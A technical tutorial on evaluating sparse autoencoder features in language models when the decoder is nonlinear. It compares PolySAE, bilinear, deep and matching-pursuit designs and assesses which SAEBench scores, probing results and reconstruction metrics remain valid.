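# How to evaluate sparse autoencoder features when the decoder is nonlinear

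## What changes when the decoder is no longer a sum

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity in units a person can read. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, it computes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 Small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, $d$ is 768. Later layers use these vectors to predict the next token.

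Single coordinates of $x$ are mostly hard to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that individual neurons fire in several unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

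It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a code $z$, a much longer vector whose entries are nearly all zero:

$$z = S(\mathrm{ReLU}(E^{\top}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}))$$

Each coordinate $z_i$ is a latent. The matrix $E$ holds one reading direction per latent, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $S$ keeps only a few of the rest, for instance the $K$ largest (the "TopK" rule). The decoder $g$ then goes back from the code to an activation:

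$$g(z) = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a fixed vector that belongs to latent $i$ and $b$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that $g(z)$ is close to $x$ while few latents are active. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) used codes of 16,384 entries, of which 64 were active on each token. A latent is a number, and its feature is the property of the input that an evaluator takes that number to represent, such as "this text is about coffee". Evaluation mostly consists of testing whether such interpretations are correct.

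Even in a standard SAE, the map from $x$ to its reconstruction is nonlinear, because ReLU and the selection step are nonlinear. Only the decoder is additive. It computes the reconstruction as a weighted sum, and many standard tools implicitly depend on this.

### The hypothesis inside the sum

The linear representation hypothesis is the theory behind the sum. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) gives a bare definition, under which an activation satisfies the hypothesis if $x = \sum_i z_i w_i$ for some dictionary of directions $w_i$ and some sparse set of levels $z_i$. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives a stricter one. It requires far more directions than dimensions, directions of length one, and near-orthogonality, meaning that no two directions have a dot product larger than some small $\varepsilon$.

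The last condition lets a linear readout recover each latent's level when few latents are active and $\varepsilon$ is small. The dot product of $x$ with direction $w_i$ is $z_i$ plus leakage from the other active latents, which is at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of their levels. The strict hypothesis therefore combines two claims, that concepts combine by addition and that a dot product can detect each one. An additive decoder implements the first claim and a linear encoder implements the second, and we can give up either one and keep the other.

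Dooms and colleagues treat hypotheses of this kind as working assumptions that any dictionary method needs, and say experiments must determine whether they are true. Experiments show that many concepts behave like directions, but *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites earlier work that found exceptions. These include "onion-like" representations in a simple copying task, which no linear readout can recover, and concepts such as the days of the week, which take up more than one dimension.

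Koromilas and colleagues object to additive decoders on linguistic grounds: "administrators" is more than a stem plus a suffix, and "Starbucks" is more than a star plus coffee. Suppose an SAE has a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent, and both fire on the token "Starbucks". An additive decoder can only combine them into a point in the plane that their two vectors span. If the language model's activation for the company lies off that plane, the SAE must either use a separate latent for Starbucks or accept the error. Koromilas and colleagues concede that a separate latent works well enough for reconstruction, but the dictionary then shows no connection between "Starbucks" and its parts.

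### Where each design puts its nonlinearity

PolySAE, the design that Koromilas and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, leaves the encoder as it was and adds quadratic and cubic terms to the decoder:

$$g(z) = b + y_1 + \lambda_2 y_2 + \lambda_3 y_3$$

The scalars $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned, and at zero they give back an ordinary SAE. Written naively, the quadratic part would need one vector for every pair of latents, which for GPT-2 Small comes to some 200 billion numbers. PolySAE gets round this with a shared projection $U$, a matrix with one row $u_i$ per latent and $R_1$ orthonormal columns:

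$$y_1 = C^{(1)}(U^{\top}z), \qquad y_2 = C^{(2)}(p * p), \qquad y_3 = C^{(3)}(q * q * q)$$

Here $p$ is the first $R_2$ entries of $U^{\top}z$, $q$ is the first $R_3$ entries, and the star means multiplication entry by entry. The decoder thus squeezes the code down to a short list of numbers, squares or cubes each of them, and maps the results back into activation space. The squaring is what makes latents interact, since the square of a weighted sum of latents contains the product of every pair. Multiplied out, with $d_i = C^{(1)}u_i$, the whole thing reads

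$$g(z) = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, m_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, t_{ijk}$$

where $m_{ij}$ and $t_{ijk}$ are the vectors that the low-rank machinery implies for each pair and each triple. The decoder direction of a latent in PolySAE is the first-order vector $d_i$. The parts that depend on the product of two or more latents are the interaction terms. The double sum also includes $i = j$, so a latent has a squared term of its own, and this will matter for the question of scale.

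The ranks $(R_1, R_2, R_3)$ were (768, 64, 64) for GPT-2 Small, (1024, 128, 128) for Pythia-410M, (2048, 128, 128) for Pythia-1.4B and (2304, 128, 128) for Gemma-2-2B. The first rank lets the linear part fill the whole activation space, but the other two are restrictive. In GPT-2 Small, the interactions of about 134 million pairs of latents all lie in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions out of 768. Koromilas and colleagues see this as an advantage because it favours a few reusable ways of combining latents over arbitrary pairwise rules, and keeps the extra parameters under 3% of the SAE. For an evaluator, it also means that the "star × coffee" vector is a mixture of the same 64 columns as every other pair's vector.

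A polynomial decoder, like an additive one, takes only the code as input, so it cannot distinguish composition from co-occurrence when the codes are identical. Koromilas and colleagues give the example of "Starbucks" in a sentence about espresso and beer. Two PolySAE latents are active on that token, one with top tokens "star" and "stars" and the other with "coffee" and "tea", while the ordinary SAE's latent there has "Apple" and "Google" as its top tokens. They conclude that a linear model cannot distinguish the composition from mere co-occurrence. But if the same two latents fired at the same levels on a token about a film star with a cappuccino, and the rest of the code matched, PolySAE would return the same vector for both tokens, just as an additive decoder would. The interaction term moves the reconstruction off the plane spanned by the two latents' decoder directions whenever both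 are active. Whether that reconstruction represents "Starbucks" depends on whether the encoder activates the two latents together only in the right cases.

Other designs put hidden layers after the code. The one in *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, sandwiches the sparse layer between dense layers of lower dimension, which have nonlinearities of their own. With a single hidden ReLU layer the decoder would be

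$$g(z) = b + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + c)$$

Such a function is piecewise linear. Each latent has a definite vector as long as the same hidden units stay on, but that vector changes when another latent switches a hidden unit on or off. Unlike PolySAE, this decoder has no table of pair coefficients to look up. The post reports that the resulting features were at least as interpretable as those of shallow SAEs, and describes this as surprising for anyone who thinks SAEs work entirely because the superposition hypothesis is accurate. That may be right, but the result could equally be a sign that looking interpretable is a weak test of whether a decoder has the right form.

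*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) keeps the usual SAE decoder and trains two paths alongside it, a linear "integration" path and a nonlinear path built on a factorization machine. The reconstruction is the sum of all three outputs. They are trained on activations from the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, and the code has 50,000 latents, of which 1,024 are active. The factorization machine gives each latent a learned vector of 300 numbers and computes half the difference between the square of the sum and the sum of the squares, which leaves only the products of distinct latents. A small network with a ReLU then processes those products. Claflin acknowledges that the result mixes pairs, triples and larger combinations, which are hard to separate.

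According to the printed formula, the linear integration path is also a weighted sum of latents. If it takes the same code as input as the ordinary decoder, an evaluator can add its weights to the decoder's columns, and only the factorization machine is nonlinear. The factorization machine makes up 6% of the added components by mean absolute weight. An evaluator who takes the ordinary decoder's columns as this model's directions therefore misses part of the linear term, even before considering interactions.

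Bilinear autoencoders do something different again. In the version of Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, a latent is a product of two dot products, $z_i = (l_i^{\top}x)(r_i^{\top}x)$. Dooms and colleagues later generalised this to

$$z_i = x^{\top} W_i\, x$$

with one symmetric matrix $W_i$ per latent. Such a latent can respond to an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid in activation space, where an ordinary SAE latent responds to everything on one side of a plane. A concept whose examples lie on a circle needs one latent of rank two. The decoder then aims at the matrix $X = xx^{\top}$, which holds the products of all pairs of coordinates of $x$, and not at $x$:

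$$\hat{X} = \sum_i z_i W_i$$

This decoder is additive in the space of matrices, with one fixed matrix per latent. Converting its output back to a vector is difficult because $\hat{X}$ is generally not of the form $\hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}$ for any $\hat{x}$. The sign of the activation is also lost, since $x$ and $-x$ produce the same $X$. The leading eigenvector of $\hat{X}$ could serve as a stand-in, but computing it adds a nonlinear step and doesn't recover the sign. An evaluator therefore has no reconstructed vector ready to insert into the language model.

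By contrast, MP-SAE, the design in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, has an elaborate encoder and a plain decoder. Its encoder runs matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. It finds the dictionary direction with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that direction's share, and repeats this on the remainder for a set number of steps. Since each remainder depends on the earlier choices, a latent's level can be a highly nonlinear function of $x$. MP-SAE therefore drops the linear-readout half of the hypothesis but keeps the other half, because the reconstruction is still the sum of the chosen directions times their levels.

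| Design | Activation to code | Code to reconstruction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | linear map, then selection | sum of fixed vectors | activation |
| MP-SAE | greedy search in steps | sum of fixed vectors | activation |
| PolySAE | linear map, then selection | sum plus pair and triple terms | activation |
| Claflin's joint model | SAE encoder with TopK | sum plus factorization machine | activation |
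| Deep SAE | dense layers, then sparse layer | dense layers | activation |
| Bilinear autoencoder | quadratic forms | sum of fixed matrices | estimate of $xx^{\top}$ |

MP-SAE belongs with the standard SAE for most of what follows, although its encoder is unusual. Only the scores that rely on the third column fail.

### What the sum had provided

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the losses. Activations have three coordinates, and the offset is zero. The "star" feature points along the first axis and "coffee" along the second. Their interaction adds half the product of their levels along the third axis (squared terms are left out for now). With star at 2 and coffee at 3, the linear part is (2, 3, 0), the interaction is (0, 0, 3), and the reconstruction is (2, 3, 3).

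What does "star" contribute? With coffee absent, a star level of 2 adds (2, 0, 0). With coffee at 3, the same level adds (2, 0, 3), a vector at an angle of about 56 degrees to the first. The fixed vector per latent has gone. In PolySAE the effect of a small increase in latent $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i} = d_i + 2\lambda_2\sum_j z_j m_{ij} + 3\lambda_3\sum_{j,k} z_j z_k t_{ijk}$$

and only the first term is a property of the latent alone. Koromilas and colleagues say so openly: the contribution of a feature becomes "context-dependent". Anything that uses $d_i$ as *the* direction of the latent, such as a comparison of two dictionaries by the cosines between their columns, now describes the first-order part and is silent on the rest.

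An additive decoder fixes what a latent adds to the reconstruction, but not what the latent means. Dooms and colleagues point out that even in ordinary SAEs, a latent's meaning can depend on which others are active, because a specific latent may take over some of the cases that a general one ought to cover. In MP-SAE, even a latent's level depends on what the encoder picked earlier. In both designs, though, that level still determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

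The leave-one-out contribution of a latent is $g(z)$ minus $g(z)$ with that latent set to zero. In an additive decoder this is $z_i d_i$, and the contributions of all latents sum to the reconstruction minus the offset. In the toy case, "star" gets (2, 0, 3) and "coffee" gets (0, 3, 3), which sum to (2, 3, 6), but the reconstruction is (2, 3, 3) because the interaction is counted in full for both latents. A triple term would be counted three times. With 64 active latents, a PolySAE reconstruction contains 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so double counting is common, though its size depends on how large the interaction terms are. Several rules exist for dividing the shared part among latents, but they give different answers, and the decoder does not determine which one to use.

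The third thing lost is the scale of each latent. In an additive SAE, the level of a latent means nothing by itself, because doubling $z_i$ and halving $d_i$ gives the same reconstruction. The usual remedy is to fix the length of $d_i$ at one, as the definition in *From Flat to Hierarchical* does, or to multiply each level by the length of $d_i$. Either way, a level of 5 means that the latent adds a vector of length 5, so levels are comparable across latents and across dictionaries.

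With a polynomial decoder, no single length gives a latent's scale. Suppose that a latent, when it is the only one active, contributes $z$ along its decoder direction and $0.1z^2$ along a perpendicular axis. At level 1, the contribution has length 1.005 and points almost along the decoder direction. At level 10, it has length 14.1 and points 45 degrees away. PolySAE's training algorithm has an option that sets each latent's scale to the length of the decoded output when that latent is 1 and all others are 0. This convention is sensible, but it measures each latent alone and at one level, while in use the latent takes other levels and is active alongside 63 others. With the option on, the TopK rule ranks latents by their rescaled values, so the convention affects which latents are in the code.

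Claflin's model gives some evidence that column length can mislead in practice. In an ordinary SAE, the squared lengths of the latents' weight vectors clustered near 0.4. In the joint model they split into two groups, one around 0.05 and one around 0.37. The short ones had a larger share of their weight in the integration paths (82.8%, against 71.3% for the long ones). Pruning latents with short columns as unimportant would have removed the ones that the interaction component uses most. Claflin also reports a correlation of −0.987 between squared length and integration share, but the share is a fraction of a total that includes the ordinary decoder's weight, so a short column raises it almost automatically. The split into two groups is better evidence because it does not depend on that fraction. All these figures concern weights, and a latent with large weights may seldom fire.

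Bilinear autoencoders keep all these properties in the space of matrices, where each latent has its $W_i$, the contributions add, and the size of $W_i$ works as a norm. None of these properties hold for $x$ itself.

### Additive activations and additive effects

The points above concern only the reconstruction. Even an additive decoder doesn't guarantee that the latents' effects on the language model add up, because the layers after the SAE contain attention, normalisation and further nonlinear units. For example, a later unit might respond by the amount to which the sum of the first two coordinates exceeds 4. Given the additive reconstruction (2, 3, 0), it outputs 1. Removing either "star" or "coffee" reduces the output to 0, so each latent has a measured effect of 1. These effects sum to 2, although the full response was only 1. Since the decoder here is a plain sum, the interaction arises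 entirely downstream.

Interactions in the output can arise outside the decoder, and some decoder interactions have no effect on the output. The "star × coffee" term from the earlier example moved the reconstruction by 3 units, but it would not change that same unit's response, because the unit ignores the third coordinate.

Claflin trained a second SAE, with 7,500 latents, on the dense vectors inside the factorization machine, and picked out the latent whose activity varied most over a set of prompts that crossed formal and informal with emotional and neutral. Clamping that latent to between −4 and 4 times its value changed the model's scores for words such as "perhaps" and "totally", and the changes showed an interaction between formality and emotion (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). The later layers of OpenLLaMA-3B could produce such a pattern from an additive change, so the pattern alone does not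 show that the interaction is in the decoder. The control, in which clamping the linear integration weights gave no interaction, is stronger evidence. Claflin chose the latent for its activity on the prompts and not for its effect on the word scores, which reduces the concern about selection, but one latent out of 7,500 at p = 0.027 is still thin evidence for a claim about how the model represents formality and emotion together. One can determine whether two latents interact in the decoder from $g$ alone, without running the language model.

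## Which standard scores still apply

SAEs are usually scored with SAEBench, a public suite of eight tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, all with additive decoders. Researchers had until then mostly judged a new SAE by how well it reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and the results showed that this can mislead. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, did worse than TopK SAEs on reconstruction but had the best results of any design on five of the eight scores. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the scores into one number because the weights would be arbitrary. An evaluator working with a nonlinear decoder therefore has to check separately whether each score still applies.

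### What each score depends on

The decoder's form affects a score only through the quantities used to calculate it. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scoring use only the latents. Loss recovered, which compares the language model's next-token predictions with and without the SAE, uses the whole reconstruction. The absorption score multiplies a latent's activation $z_i$ by its decoder direction $d_i$, so it relies on $z_i d_i$ being everything the latent adds to the reconstruction. The other four scores are calculated by changing some latents, rerunning the decoder and measuring the effect.

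| Score | What enters the calculation | Verdict for a nonlinear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | latents only | unchanged, apart from how one selects latents |
| Automated interpretability | latents only | unchanged |
| Loss recovered | whole reconstruction | unchanged |
| Feature absorption | single decoder directions | redefine |
| RAVEL | change when latents take another token's levels | unchanged, with the full decoder |
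| Unlearning | change when latents take negative levels | redefine |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | change when latents go to zero | drop |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | change when latents go to zero | drop |

The unlearning test needs a new definition because it relies on negative latent levels. To suppress a language model's knowledge of dangerous biology, it sets chosen latents to a negative level wherever they fire. In an additive decoder, a level of −5 adds the exact opposite of what a level of 5 adds, but a polynomial decoder's squared term is the same for both, so the intervention reverses only part of the latent's contribution. ReLU also never outputs a negative level, so the decoder was never trained on one.

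RAVEL works with any decoder that returns an activation, although with a nonlinear decoder the effect of replacing a latent depends on the latents left in place. SCR and TPP would also run, but they are worth dropping because they are unreliable even for ordinary SAEs. A bilinear autoencoder returns an estimate of $xx^{\top}$ rather than an activation, so only the two scores that use latents alone work on it without changes.

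An experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports this sorting. Chanin shuffled the decoder vectors of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent had another latent's vector, and left the encoder unchanged. Sparse probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to −0.002. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but that drop is less certain because TPP's spread between random seeds on the intact SAE was 0.029.

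Chanin counts the two scores that didn't change as failures, because a good benchmark's score should change when the dictionary is scrambled. The same procedure is useful for checking whether an unfamiliar score depends on the decoder, which it doesn't if the score stays the same. When the decoder has no columns to shuffle, an evaluator can permute the entries of the code just before decoding.

### Sparse probing

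Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a text is in French. For each task, the evaluator cuts 4,000 training texts off at 128 tokens, runs them through the encoder, and averages each latent's activation over the tokens in each text. The evaluator then picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative texts, trains a logistic regression on them, and tests it on 1,000 new texts. With $k = 1$, a high score means one latent nearly matches the concept. A newer variant in the suite, sae-probes, has 113 datasets and tunes the regression's penalty strength by cross-validation.

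None of this involves the decoder, but the selection step compares raw activation levels, which matters more when latents have no natural scale. Suppose one latent is at 1 on every positive text and at 0 on every negative one, while another is at 10 on 30% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, and at 0 on the rest. The mean differences are 1 and 2, so the procedure picks the second latent, which has an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.43 on balanced classes, even though the first separates the classes perfectly. With a polynomial decoder, it's therefore safer to select latents by a measure that ignores scale.

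A latent can also score high even if the decoder doesn't use it as its label suggests. Suppose now that the interaction between the earlier "star" and "coffee" latents subtracts, along the star axis, a third of the product of their levels. With star at 2 and coffee at 3, the linear term adds 2 along that axis and the interaction subtracts 2. The star latent fires on every mention of a star and gets a perfect probe score, yet when coffee is at 3 it contributes nothing along its own direction. With an additive decoder, the evaluator could rule this out by comparing $d_i$ once with the direction of a probe trained on the activations, but one comparison isn't enough with a nonlinear decoder because the latent's effect depends on which other latents are active.

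Averaging over tokens also hides whether two latents fire on the same token. Both can have high averages on a text without ever firing together, but the interaction terms of a decoder like PolySAE's depend on latents that fire together on a token. A probe on two latents averaged this way therefore gives little evidence about whether the decoder ever combines them.

### Automated interpretability scoring

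Here a language model replaces the labelled dataset. SAEBench draws 1,000 latents at random from those that ever fire. For each latent, it collects some texts with the highest activations and others sampled in proportion to activation, and marks the tokens where the latent fires. GPT-4o mini writes a short explanation of the latent from these texts. In a second call, the model receives the explanation and 14 new texts in shuffled order: ten random ones, two with very high activations, and two sampled in proportion to activation. It predicts which texts activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.

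Because of the mix of texts, a judge that always answers "no" gets ten out of 14 right, or 0.71, if none of the random texts activates the latent. Chanin scored an SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents as the real SAE. It got 0.694, while the real SAE got 0.790 under the same settings. The usable range is therefore much narrower than 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 is poor.

The explanation describes when a latent fires but, as the shuffled decoder showed, it can't describe what the decoder does with the latent. When the decoder is nonlinear, choosing example texts by the latent's level widens this gap. In an additive SAE, the texts where a latent's level is highest are also those where it adds the longest vector to the reconstruction. When latents interact, a moderate level alongside the right partner can add more than a high level alone. An evaluator could therefore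 rank the texts by the length of the latent's leave-one-out contribution and ask for a second explanation. If the two explanations differ, the latent's label describes when it fires but not how the decoder uses it.

### How much noise the scores carry

Chanin's audit covers six of the suite's scores, counting the two versions of sparse probing separately, and puts them through three tests. In one, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE was a public one for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, and any spread between runs is noise in the score itself. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five runs, one can calculate how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference passes a two-sided test at the 95% level:

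$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average of its two parts | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
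| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. RAVEL's low threshold holds only for the average of its two parts, because each part varies nearly twenty times as much between seeds as the average does, and the variations cancel. With five runs per SAE, the same formula has more degrees of freedom and the threshold falls to about $1.5s$, which is 0.013 for one-latent sparse probing. Chanin prints $1.0s$, which doesn't follow from the formula.

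Chanin tested the validity of the standard scores by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations, which are sparse sums of 16,384 known directions, and comparing each score with how closely the decoder vectors matched those directions. Sparse probing with 16 latents did reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for logical combinations of them. TPP with ten latents removed had a correlation of −0.03. SCR with ten latents removed gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, its correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

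It is surprising that sparse probing tracks decoder quality at all, because it doesn't use the decoder. The likely reason is that in SAEs trained the ordinary way, a good encoder comes with a good decoder. But the artificial activations are sums by construction, and all 35 SAEs have additive decoders. It is unknown whether sparse probing would also track the quality of a nonlinear decoder, and testing this would require artificial activations with known interaction terms.

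The remaining test tracked scores as the SAEs trained, assuming that a sound score should rise. TPP fell during training for all four SAEs in the main comparison when 50 or more latents were removed. SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of ten latents removed. Chanin concludes that nobody should use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs, and the evidence seems strong enough to accept that conclusion.

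Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. For one-latent sparse probing, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance in scores, the training seed for 71%, and fluctuation within a run for the rest. For the one-latent sae-probes version, the variant accounted for 27% and the seed for 8%. The 3.5-point threshold for standard sparse probing therefore covers only the smaller source of noise, and two SAEs of the same design can differ by more than that just because training started from different random weights.

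### PolySAE's probing gains

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs using standard sparse probing with one latent per task. They trained both on four language models with three sparsifiers: TopK, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest levels across a batch of tokens, so the number kept per token can vary. Every dictionary had 16,384 latents with $K = 64$. The six datasets cover languages, professions, news topics, programming languages, and the sentiment and product category of Amazon reviews. The mean F1 scores for SAE and PolySAE, in percent, were as follows.

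| Language model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 67.1 → 77.9 | 65.7 → 78.0 | 65.7 → 77.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 → 77.0 | 65.0 → 77.3 | 64.2 → 74.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 → 81.9 | 64.6 → 76.4 | 64.4 → 72.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 → 68.4 | 64.8 → 69.4 | 60.9 → 65.6 |

The average gain is 8.3 points. Each gain is a single figure without error bars, and Chanin's thresholds are for accuracy, so the thresholds are only a rough guide to F1. Even so, 11 of the 12 gains exceed 3.5 points. All 12 are positive, which would have about a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening if each pair of SAEs were an independent coin toss. PolySAE's training plausibly produces single latents that classify these texts better.

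The size of the gain is credible on GPT-2 Small, where it is 10.8 to 12.3 points for all three sparsifiers, but not on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. There, the TopK gain of 0.7 points is well within the noise, and the other two gains, 4.6 and 4.7, depend heavily on Europarl, the language identification dataset. With BatchTopK, F1 rose by 24.5 points on Europarl and fell by 14.7 on Amazon sentiment. Without Europarl, the model's average gain across the three sparsifiers drops from 3.3 points to 0.7.

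F1 is also hard to interpret without knowing the share of positive texts, $\pi$. A classifier that labels every text positive has an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is 33% at $\pi = 0.2$, the lowest share that SAEBench allows, and 67% for balanced classes. If the tasks were close to balanced, many of the ordinary SAEs in the table did no better than this classifier. Reporting accuracy or sae-probes figures alongside F1 would settle whether they did.

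PolySAE's lead also shrinks when the probe gets more latents. Koromilas and colleagues report how much F1 rises from one latent to five, and find a smaller rise for PolySAE in nine of the 12 cases. They take this as a sign that PolySAE concentrates a concept in fewer latents. Adding the rises to the one-latent scores shows that PolySAE's average lead at five latents is 5.5 points, and that the ordinary SAE is ahead on Gemma-2-2B with TopK, 84.6 to 77.6. Concentration in one latent is useful to someone who wants to label latents, but it means that part of the eight-point lead doesn't come from the code holding more information.

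It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the interaction terms. The probe doesn't use the decoder, so these terms can only have helped by changing what the encoder learned. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the interactions absorb variation due to context and leave the latents more focused. But PolySAE also passes all latents through a shared projection with orthonormal columns, which an ordinary SAE doesn't have. In their ablation on GPT-2 Small, making the columns orthonormal raised F1 from 75.0 to 77.9. Chanin's figures for a GPT-2 Small SAE put the smallest reliable difference at about 2.4 points, so this increase may be real, but the one-point drop from lowering the ranks can't be distinguished from noise. Every variant in the ablation has interaction terms, so measuring their contribution would require a control SAE with the same orthonormal projection and $\lambda_2 = \lambda_3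 = 0$.

### Wasserstein distances and scale

Koromilas and colleagues also report that the Wasserstein distances between the latents' activation levels on positive and negative texts are 2 to 10 times larger with PolySAE. They read this as evidence that the classes are better separated, not just easier to split at one threshold.

The 1-Wasserstein distance between two equally large sets of numbers is the average distance one has to move the members of one set to turn it into the other, using the cheapest matching. Multiply every number by $c$ and each move becomes $c$ times as long, while the cheapest matching stays the same:

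$$W_1(cA, cB) = c\,W_1(A, B) \qquad (c > 0)$$

Suppose a latent's activation is 0 on all negative texts, 2 on half the positive texts, and 0 on the other half. The distance between its activations on the two sets is 1. If the encoder's output triples and the decoder divides its input by 3 to compensate, the reconstruction and the best achievable F1 stay the same, but the distance becomes 3.

PolySAE may have larger levels because the rows of its projection $U$ are short. The columns of $U$ are orthonormal, so the squared lengths of its rows add up to $R_1$. The root-mean-square row length is therefore $\sqrt{R_1/16384}$, or 0.22 on GPT-2 Small. Unless the matrix $C^{(1)}$ compensates for these short rows, the latents have to grow.

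Koromilas and colleagues don't mention rescaling levels when they describe the distance, and they don't state in their list of training settings whether they turned on the option to rescale by decoder norm. Even with the option on, their printed algorithm divides the factor out again after choosing the top $K$. So scale appears to be uncontrolled, though one could check this directly in their public code.

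The PolySAE paper's own figures suggest the same, at least for TopK. These are the ratios of PolySAE's distance to the ordinary SAE's, next to the changes in F1.

| Language model (TopK) | Ratio of distances over six datasets | Change in F1 over six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.9 to 2.4 | +5.7 to +18.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 3.3 to 3.5 | +0.6 to +14.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.5 to 4.9 | −1.0 to +18.6 |
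| Gemma-2-2B | 2.3 to 2.6 | −7.3 to +8.2 |

The ratio is nearly constant within each language model, as a common factor on all latents would produce. If better separation had caused the larger distances, the ratio should be higher where F1 improved more. For the other two sparsifiers, the ratios vary more (from about 4 to 15 for Pythia-410M with BatchTopK), so scale is probably not the whole explanation there. Across all three sparsifiers, the distance rose in all 72 comparisons, including the seven in which F1 fell. On Amazon sentiment with Gemma-2-2B and BatchTopK, the distance grew 3.6-fold while F1 dropped from 71.1 to 56.4.

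Two substitutes avoid the problem. The first is the distance divided by the standard deviation of the latent's levels across both classes combined. In the example, with equally many positive and negative texts, this is 1.15 whether the latent's level is 2 or 6. The second is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive text has a higher level than a random negative one, counting ties as half. In the example, the AUC is 0.75 at either level.

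AUC suits nonlinear decoders better than the standardised distance does because it depends only on the order of the activation levels. If a decoder squares a latent, it isn't obvious whether to measure it as $z_i$ or $z_i^2$. The choice changes the standardised distance but not AUC. However, AUC undervalues rare latents. A latent that fires on a tenth of the positive texts and none of the negative ones scores only 0.55 despite its perfect precision, so evaluators should report precision and recall alongside AUC.

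## Measuring reconstruction

The usual measures of reconstruction compare the original activation $x$ with the decoder's output $g(z)$, so they work for any decoder that returns an activation. But how much we can learn about the latents from a good score depends on the decoder.

### Squared error, unexplained variance and loss recovered

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between activation and reconstruction over $N$ tokens:

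$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - g(z_n)\rVert^2$$

Some implementations also divide by the number of coordinates. Either way, the MSE depends on how large the activations are, so it can't rank SAEs trained on different language models. Koromilas and colleagues report an MSE of 0.03 for an ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-410M and 1.59 for one on Gemma-2-2B, but the Gemma SAE preserves its language model's predictions better.

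The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the scale by dividing by the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - g(z_n)\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a decoder that always outputs the mean. The pooled formula divides total squared error by total variance, while a second convention calculates the fraction for each coordinate and then averages. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 and a squared error of 1, and another has a variance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The pooled formula gives 0.015 and the averaged one gives 0.255, so it matters which one a paper used.

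Loss recovered tests the reconstruction inside the language model. The evaluator replaces $x$ with $g(z)$ at one layer, lets the later layers run, and measures the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token. Two reference runs set the scale, one with the activation intact and one with it destroyed, for instance by setting it to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{destroyed}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{destroyed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

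For example, if the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 10.0 with the activation destroyed and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the score is (10.0 − 3.2)/(10.0 − 3.0), or 0.971. If the evaluator instead replaces the activation with its mean, and the loss rises only to 7.0, the same reconstruction scores (7.0 − 3.2)/(7.0 − 3.0), or 0.95. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same destroyed baseline.

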